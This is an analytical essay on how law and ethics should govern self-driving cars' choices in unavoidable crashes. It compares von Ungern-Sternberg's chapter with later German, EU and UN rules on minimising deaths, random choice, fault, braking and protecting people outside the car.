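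Von Ungern-Sternberg called this text "rather cryptic". In 2019, she quoted the passage about equal reductions in risk in support of her own view, while acknowledging the disagreement. Rule 8 of the report is harder for her to use, because it states that genuine dilemmas depend on the actual situation and that nobody can program an ethically unquestionable answer to them. She wants a legislature to write an answer in advance. The rule does not refute her, since a car has to do something and her answer need not be beyond question, but the commission was clearly less confident than she is that general rules can settle such dilemmas. The German legislature later left open whether a car may be programmed to save more people.

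### Who gains when the car counts

Whether minimising deaths reduces everyone's risk depends on who is usually in the smaller group. Suppose there are 100 crashes in which a car must hit either five people or one, and everyone it hits dies. Cars that minimise deaths kill 100 people in total. Cars that toss a coin kill about 300, because they hit the five about 50 times and the one about 50 times. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six people in a crash has a 1 in 6 chance of dying under minimisation and a 1 in 2 chance under the coin toss, so they should prefer minimisation.

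The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin defend minimisation by arguing that a rule made before anyone knows who the victims will be respects everybody's interests, because it improves everybody's chances. Von Ungern-Sternberg was not convinced that this argument could overcome a strict moral prohibition, but two years later she presented it as philosophical support for her position.

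But people are not equally likely to be in each group. Pedestrians are often alone, while cars may carry several people. Suppose that in 80 of 100 crashes a lone pedestrian faces a car with two people in it, and that in the other 20 two pedestrians face a car with one:

| Rule | Pedestrians killed | Car occupants killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Minimise deaths | 80 | 20 | 100 |

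Minimisation saves 50 lives in this example, but a third more pedestrians die. It doesn't meet the commission's condition, because the risk falls for people in cars but rises for pedestrians. In practice, minimisation would often give passengers the priority that von Ungern-Sternberg rejects.

Her claim that group size is coincidental is therefore true of a single crash but doubtful across all traffic. Most people walk on some days and ride on others, so part of the imbalance evens out over a lifetime, though not for those who rarely travel by car. A legislature would need to know how many people cars and pavements typically hold before it could call the rule neutral.

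### The European right to life

The constitutional objection may be weaker outside Germany. Kirchmair examines Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life, and concludes that it arguably neither forbids nor requires a rule that saves the larger group. He agrees with von Ungern-Sternberg on the result, but she says that the state does not interfere with the right to life when it prescribes such a rule, while he says that it does and must justify the interference. His starting point is more candid, since the person in the smaller group dies because of the rule.

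Article 2 lists the purposes for which force may cause death, such as defending someone against unlawful violence, and Kirchmair admits that none of them fits a car crash. He looks for support in the European Court of Human Rights' ruling on the Moscow theatre siege, where Russian forces used gas against terrorists holding hostages. The Court accepted the use of gas although it endangered the hostages, because they had a real chance of survival. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the people it endangered. A car that hits a pedestrian to spare others does not benefit that pedestrian.

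Kirchmair is also more critical of random choice. A lottery between a larger and a smaller group leads to more deaths overall than always saving the larger group, and he doubts that a state which chose a lottery would fulfil its duty to protect life. In the example of five against one, the coin toss leads to 200 additional deaths. Von Ungern-Sternberg would answer that states are free to choose their means of protection. That freedom is easy to defend when the methods save similar numbers of people, but much harder when one method predictably results in three times as many deaths. Kirchmair expects only a ruling by the European Court to settle the matter.

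### Braking instead of choosing

Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) give public opinion a larger role in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. They propose that lawmakers compare what people want with what moral theories recommend, and use human rights to decide when the result is unclear. They regard the widespread preference for saving the larger group as perhaps their most important finding, but they do not accept every way of saving it. In one of their examples, a car with failed brakes is heading for five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small self-driving car with one passenger into its path. They consider this wrong, though a network of cars programmed only to minimise deaths would have to do it.

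Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6 percent of participants in a survey by Bigman and Gray wanted to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment. In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) argues from the supplementary data that the figures may be reversed, with 81.6 percent choosing equal treatment and only 17.9 percent choosing to save more people. If he is right, the public preference for saving more people is much less secure than the book suggests. It would still be unclear what the participants who chose equal treatment wanted, since treating five people and one equally could mean a lottery, a car that never swerves, or a refusal to choose.

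Hölzer himself proposes that a car should brake and not swerve. A car that swerves may go out of control or hit someone it has not detected, and other road users may react unpredictably. If it leaves the road, it may also roll over or hit an obstacle. He cites UN Regulation 157, which covers lane-keeping systems in level 3 cars. The regulation allows such a car to swerve only if this is at least as safe for everyone as braking, causes no collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake unmanageably hard. These conditions rule out swerving into one person to save five.

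Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, though he wrote the review as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg. A braking rule would suit a manufacturer, which would not have to program a choice between victims. His technical argument is still sound and applies to most cars now on the road. But it depends on uncertainty, and he recommends the rule only until cars can manage that uncertainty. If a car could reliably predict that braking would kill five people and swerving only one, lawmakers would again have to decide whether it should stay in its lane.

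### Where the car may crash

Von Ungern-Sternberg had already considered a rule of this kind on legal grounds. She argues that the law can define who is exposed to the danger of an unstoppable car. The definition could cover anyone the car can reach, even on private land, or all road users, including pedestrians on the pavement and cyclists on cycle lanes. It could also be limited to people on the road itself, or to people in the lane where the car is already driving. A legislature would implement its choice by forbidding the car to leave the public traffic space, the road or the lane.

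A possible argument for a narrow area is that motor vehicles cause the danger and their passengers benefit, so people on foot or on bicycles should not become deliberate victims. A possible reply is that everyone benefits from road transport because it delivers everyone's goods. Von Ungern-Sternberg finds predictability more convincing than either argument. If cars never leave their lane, manufacturers and road users know where the danger is and can act on that knowledge. In 2019, von Ungern-Sternberg compared such a limit to rails, which physically confine a train.

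A car that predictably stays in its lane can kill more people than it has to. If five people are in the lane and one is beside it, four more people die than if the car had swerved. Over 100 such crashes, with the larger group in the lane half the time, the rule leads to about 300 deaths, as many as the coin toss. Its advantage over a lottery is that people can reduce their own risk by staying off the road.

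Limiting where the car may go also removes much of the objection to minimisation. If a car may count lives only among people on the road, it never turns towards someone on the pavement, which reduces the burden on pedestrians. This combination fits the commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people, provided that the law treats everyone on the road as involved.

That proviso is the weak point. Von Ungern-Sternberg largely leaves it to the legislature, because lawmakers already distribute the risks of modern technology. Kirchmair thinks that all road users could belong to one community of danger, while Hilgendorf denies that road traffic creates one. If human dignity protects uninvolved people from being sacrificed, parliament cannot remove that protection just by declaring them involved. Von Ungern-Sternberg accepts such a limit for organ donation, since no society committed to the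 right to life treats being killed for one's organs as an ordinary risk. She does not explain why the same limit does not protect a pedestrian on the pavement.

### Counting fault

A legislature could also require cars to be programmed to take account of who caused the danger. Von Ungern-Sternberg gives the example of a car that must hit either a careless jaywalker or another pedestrian. Under such a rule, it would hit the jaywalker. This would reward careful behaviour, and the law generally allows people to be treated differently for what they do more readily than for who they are. She also relies on the aircraft judgment, which allowed lethal force against attackers because they were responsible for the threat.

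The judgment supports her less than she suggests. The Bundesverfassungsgericht stressed that the attackers knew they were risking their lives, kept to their plan and could have abandoned it at any moment. A pedestrian who crosses the road while looking at a phone has no such plan and can no longer step back by the time the car has to choose. Fault is easier to defend as a way of choosing between two people when the car must hit one of them. Many people seem to accept this use of fault. Hölzer notes that 53.1 percent of participants in Bigman and Gray's survey wanted to spare those who obeyed the rules, even though they could have chosen equal treatment.

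Von Ungern-Sternberg doubts that counting fault would work well in practice. Establishing who caused an accident often takes an investigation, and the cause may be a defect in a vehicle or the road. Children may cause accidents without being responsible for them. Even when the fault is clear, the car may be unable to hit only the person at fault. In her example, a bus driver falls asleep and the bus drifts into the opposite lane. A car that steered into the bus because the bus driver was at fault would also endanger the innocent passengers in both vehicles.

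She does not say what should happen when saving more people means hitting someone who is not at fault, as when five people cross at a red light and one waits on the pavement. A car programmed to save more people would kill the person who waited, and a car programmed to count fault would kill the five. A car that brakes in its lane would also hit the five, even if they were children, but it would not have to judge anyone's conduct.

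## Who has cited the chapter, and how does later law compare with it?

Von Ungern-Sternberg left most of these choices to legislatures, and Germany and the European Union have since made some of them. Their rules resemble her proposals in several respects, but this does not show that lawmakers used her chapter. There are few clear signs that even scholars have used it.

The only confirmed citation of the chapter is in von Ungern-Sternberg's own 2019 article in German, though there may well be others. She notes at the start of the article that some of its ideas come from the chapter. She then concentrates on the German constitution and groups the acceptable ways of distributing risk under three principles: equality, responsibility and need. Choosing at random treats everyone equally, a rule that disfavours people who cross at a red light takes account of responsibility, and a rule that spares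 the frail responds to need. She also argues that human dignity binds private programmers as well as the state. On that view, programming a car to choose its victim by age or gender was already unlawful in Germany before parliament banned it.

Other lawyers have written about the same questions without drawing on the chapter. Böning and Canny cite von Ungern-Sternberg repeatedly, but for a different chapter, in German, on the international and European law of self-driving cars. Their discussion of unavoidable crashes does not mention her, although they agree with her that the state should ban programming that distinguishes by age, gender or skin colour. They think the state has no constitutional duty to impose one particular solution on manufacturers, whereas she concluded that a choice between two people must be random.

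Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, does not mention von Ungern-Sternberg in any of his 159 notes. He describes German opinion as largely united against offsetting lives, with Eric Hilgendorf as a critic. But her chapter had already defended minimising deaths against the same constitutional objection, so German lawyers were less united than he suggests.

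### What Germany and the EU enacted

In summer 2021, Germany became the first country to enact rules for the autonomous operation of motor vehicles, as Hilgendorf reports in *Driving without a Driver*, a conference volume edited by Kischel and Rodi (2023). Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act requires these vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system. In Kirchmair's translation, the system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. When some harm is unavoidable, it must consider the importance of what is at stake and put human life first. When human life is at risk whichever way the car goes, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

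The first two rules come directly from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, and the third matches part of the commission's Rule 9. Parliament left out the rest of Rule 9, including the ban on offsetting victims against one another and the protection of uninvolved people. The commission's report is therefore enough to explain why the Act resembles the chapter, even if von Ungern-Sternberg had no influence on it.

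A decree of June 2022 added a rule on passengers. According to Kirchmair, it was a response to the Mercedes representative's statement that the company's cars would put their owners first. If a collision would endanger the people in the car, and the car can avoid it only by endangering someone else's life, the car may not treat other road users or uninvolved third parties as less worthy of protection than its occupants.

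In June 2022, Hilgendorf expected the German model to strongly influence European rules. That August, the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its Annex II also forbids cars from weighing personal characteristics or ranking people outside the car below those inside.

The table compares the chapter with these rules as of 2023, before the UN adopted its global rules for driverless systems in June 2026.

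| Question | Von Ungern-Sternberg | German Act and decree | EU Regulation 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does human life come first? | Yes, then health, then property | Yes | Not expressly, but the car must minimise risks to people |
| May the car weigh personal characteristics when lives are at risk? | No | No | No |
| May it put its occupants first? | No | No | No |
| May it put its occupants last? | No | No rule | No rule |
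| Must it save the larger group? | Only if the state requires it | No rule | No express rule |
| Must it choose at random between two people? | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| May it swerve? | The legislature may set limits | No rule | Yes, to avoid foreseeable collisions |
| May it count fault? | Yes, if the legislature allows it | No rule | No rule |

### Age, gender and vulnerability

Later law is closest to the chapter in its treatment of personal characteristics, but the German and EU bans on considering them apply only when human life is at risk. If a car had to choose between breaking a child's leg and breaking a pensioner's, the bans as worded would not stop it from considering age. The Ethics Commission had proposed a ban for every unavoidable accident.

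The bans also leave it unclear whether software may use personal characteristics to predict injuries. The German Act forbids "weighting" by such characteristics but does not address the use of age and gender in forecasts, which von Ungern-Sternberg proposed in 2019. A manufacturer could argue that predicting a person's injuries does not involve weighting. But if a car always hit men because they survive crashes more often, a man it hit would probably argue that it had weighted him by gender.

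Under the EU regulation, a car's strategy for avoiding or mitigating collisions should also take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved. This is the principle of need from her 2019 article, and it seems to conflict with the ban on weighing personal characteristics. One way to reconcile the two is her distinction between forecasts and values, which would let the car treat the frailty of old age as part of a forecast. Another is to take vulnerability to mean only that pedestrians and cyclists have no metal shell around them, which results from how they travel and so is not a personal characteristic.

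If a car had to hit either a 20-year-old cyclist or a 70-year-old one, it would spare the older cyclist on the first reading but treat them alike on the second. The second reading seems more natural in a rule about road users, and it avoids the conflict. The provision is also softer than the ban because it uses "should" rather than "shall".

### Protection for people outside the car

The decree and the EU regulation protect people outside the car from being ranked below its occupants, but they do not protect the occupants from being ranked below people outside. A car that always sacrificed its passenger to save a pedestrian would comply with the wording of both. Von Ungern-Sternberg's argument from the equal value of every life would rule out such a car, because it protects passengers as much as anyone else.

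The ban on weighing personal characteristics does not close this gap, because sitting in a car is not a characteristic in the same sense as age or gender. If it were, the separate rules on occupants would be largely unnecessary. The gap probably matters little in practice, because the drafters addressed the danger that commercial pressure makes likely, and no manufacturer has a reason to sell a car that always sacrifices its owner.

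A bigger problem is that the rules exclude one answer without specifying another. In 2019, von Ungern-Sternberg described a lorry that has left its own carriageway and is heading for a self-driving car. The car can save its passenger by swerving to the roadside, where it would kill a pedestrian. The German decree covers almost exactly this case. It forbids the car from giving its passenger priority by swerving, but does not specify whether the car must stay in its lane or may draw lots. Her chapter would require a lottery unless the legislature had required the car to stay in its lane.

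The rule still restricts manufacturers. A year before the decree, Böning and Canny had written that maximum protection for passengers might be necessary to establish self-driving cars on the market, even if it was not the most ethical solution. The German decree does not allow manufacturers to use that argument when lives are at stake.

### How many people to save

Neither German nor EU law specifies whether a car should hit one person to spare five. A manufacturer could read the German duty to reduce harm as favoring this, since one death is less harm than five. But a lawyer who thinks human dignity forbids offsetting lives would reject that reading. Kirchmair concludes that such a general duty can lead to many different outcomes.

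The EU duty to minimise risks has the same weakness, because the regulation does not specify whether a car should minimise the total risk or the highest risk to any individual. Suppose that five people each face a 20 percent risk of death if a car stays on course, and one person faces a 50 percent risk if it swerves. Swerving would minimise the total risk, causing half a death on average instead of one, but it would expose one person to a higher risk than anyone would face if the car stayed on course.

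Böning and Canny suggest that programming which ultimately protects the larger number can be constitutional if it reduces the risk to everyone involved equally. Neither option in the example does this, because swerving saves the five by endangering somebody else. Their test is useful for braking, which usually lowers the risk to everyone ahead of the car, but it helps little when the car must decide whom to steer towards.

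Von Ungern-Sternberg could not call this silence unlawful, because she thinks states may require death-toll minimisation but need not. But it leaves the decision with carmakers, and taking it away from them was one of her main reasons for legislation. Kirchmair makes the same criticism of the German Act. He adds that a law on self-driving cars has to contain numbers, because software needs more precise instructions than people do. The Act gives none, even where it sets priorities. It puts human life first but does not say when a likely grave injury outweighs a small chance of death, a question von Ungern-Sternberg raises.

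There is a case for leaving the question open. In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission decided not to offer a concrete solution for every dilemma and recommended involving the public instead. One of its reasons was that a car that normally minimises risk might have technical difficulty switching to a separate program for dilemmas. If so, there may be no distinct crash algorithm to regulate, since the choice of victim would follow from how the car always weighs risks. Somebody would still have to decide those weights, but this suggests that lawmakers should regulate how cars calculate risk in general, not just what they do in the last second.

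Von Ungern-Sternberg also wanted a democratically accountable body to decide. The German parliament put human life first and banned the weighing of personal characteristics, but the rule on passengers is in an annex to a decree. The EU rules are in an annex to a regulation the Commission adopted to implement earlier legislation. Both annexes have legal force, but neither came from the open parliamentary debate she had in mind.

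### Cars and countries without these rules

Her chapter covers cars from level 3 upwards. The crash rules in section 1e apply only to vehicles with an autonomous driving function, and the EU regulation applies only to fully automated ones. Germany regulates level 3 cars under separate provisions from 2017.

Von Ungern-Sternberg was right to include level 3 cars, because the human in one cannot help in a sudden emergency. An international association of carmakers considered four seconds long enough for a driver to take over, though Böning and Canny doubt that this is enough in complex traffic. The UN rules for automated lane keeping originally limited such cars to 60 km/h, at which a car covers about 67 metres in four seconds. Since January 2023, an amendment has allowed up to 130 km/h on motorways in states that apply it, and at that speed a car covers about 144 metres in the same time. If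 an obstacle appears any closer, the software has to deal with it alone.

Level 3 cars have at least one crash rule, since the UN regulation on lane keeping forbids them to swerve into one person to save five. The law on whether a car may sacrifice fewer people to save more is therefore clearer for level 3 cars than for cars that need no driver.

According to Kirchmair, the United States had no federal or state rules on such dilemmas in 2023. A 2021 Arizona law requires a driverless car to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its system fails, meaning a state that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not complete its trip. The law does not specify whom to spare if the car can't stop safely. California had received 486 reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles by July 2022, but these reports do not show that any car faced a tragic choice.

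American carmakers have had little reason to fill the gap. Kirchmair cites an industry review which found that only the delivery firm Nuro came close to explaining what its vehicles would do in a dilemma. Nuro said that its vehicles, which carry no passengers, would put people before cargo. Kirchmair expects manufacturers to avoid the subject unless the law forces them to address it, because discussing unavoidable deaths does not help them sell cars. Von Ungern-Sternberg had feared that companies would compete by offering selfish settings. So far, most have not said what their settings are, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether she was right.
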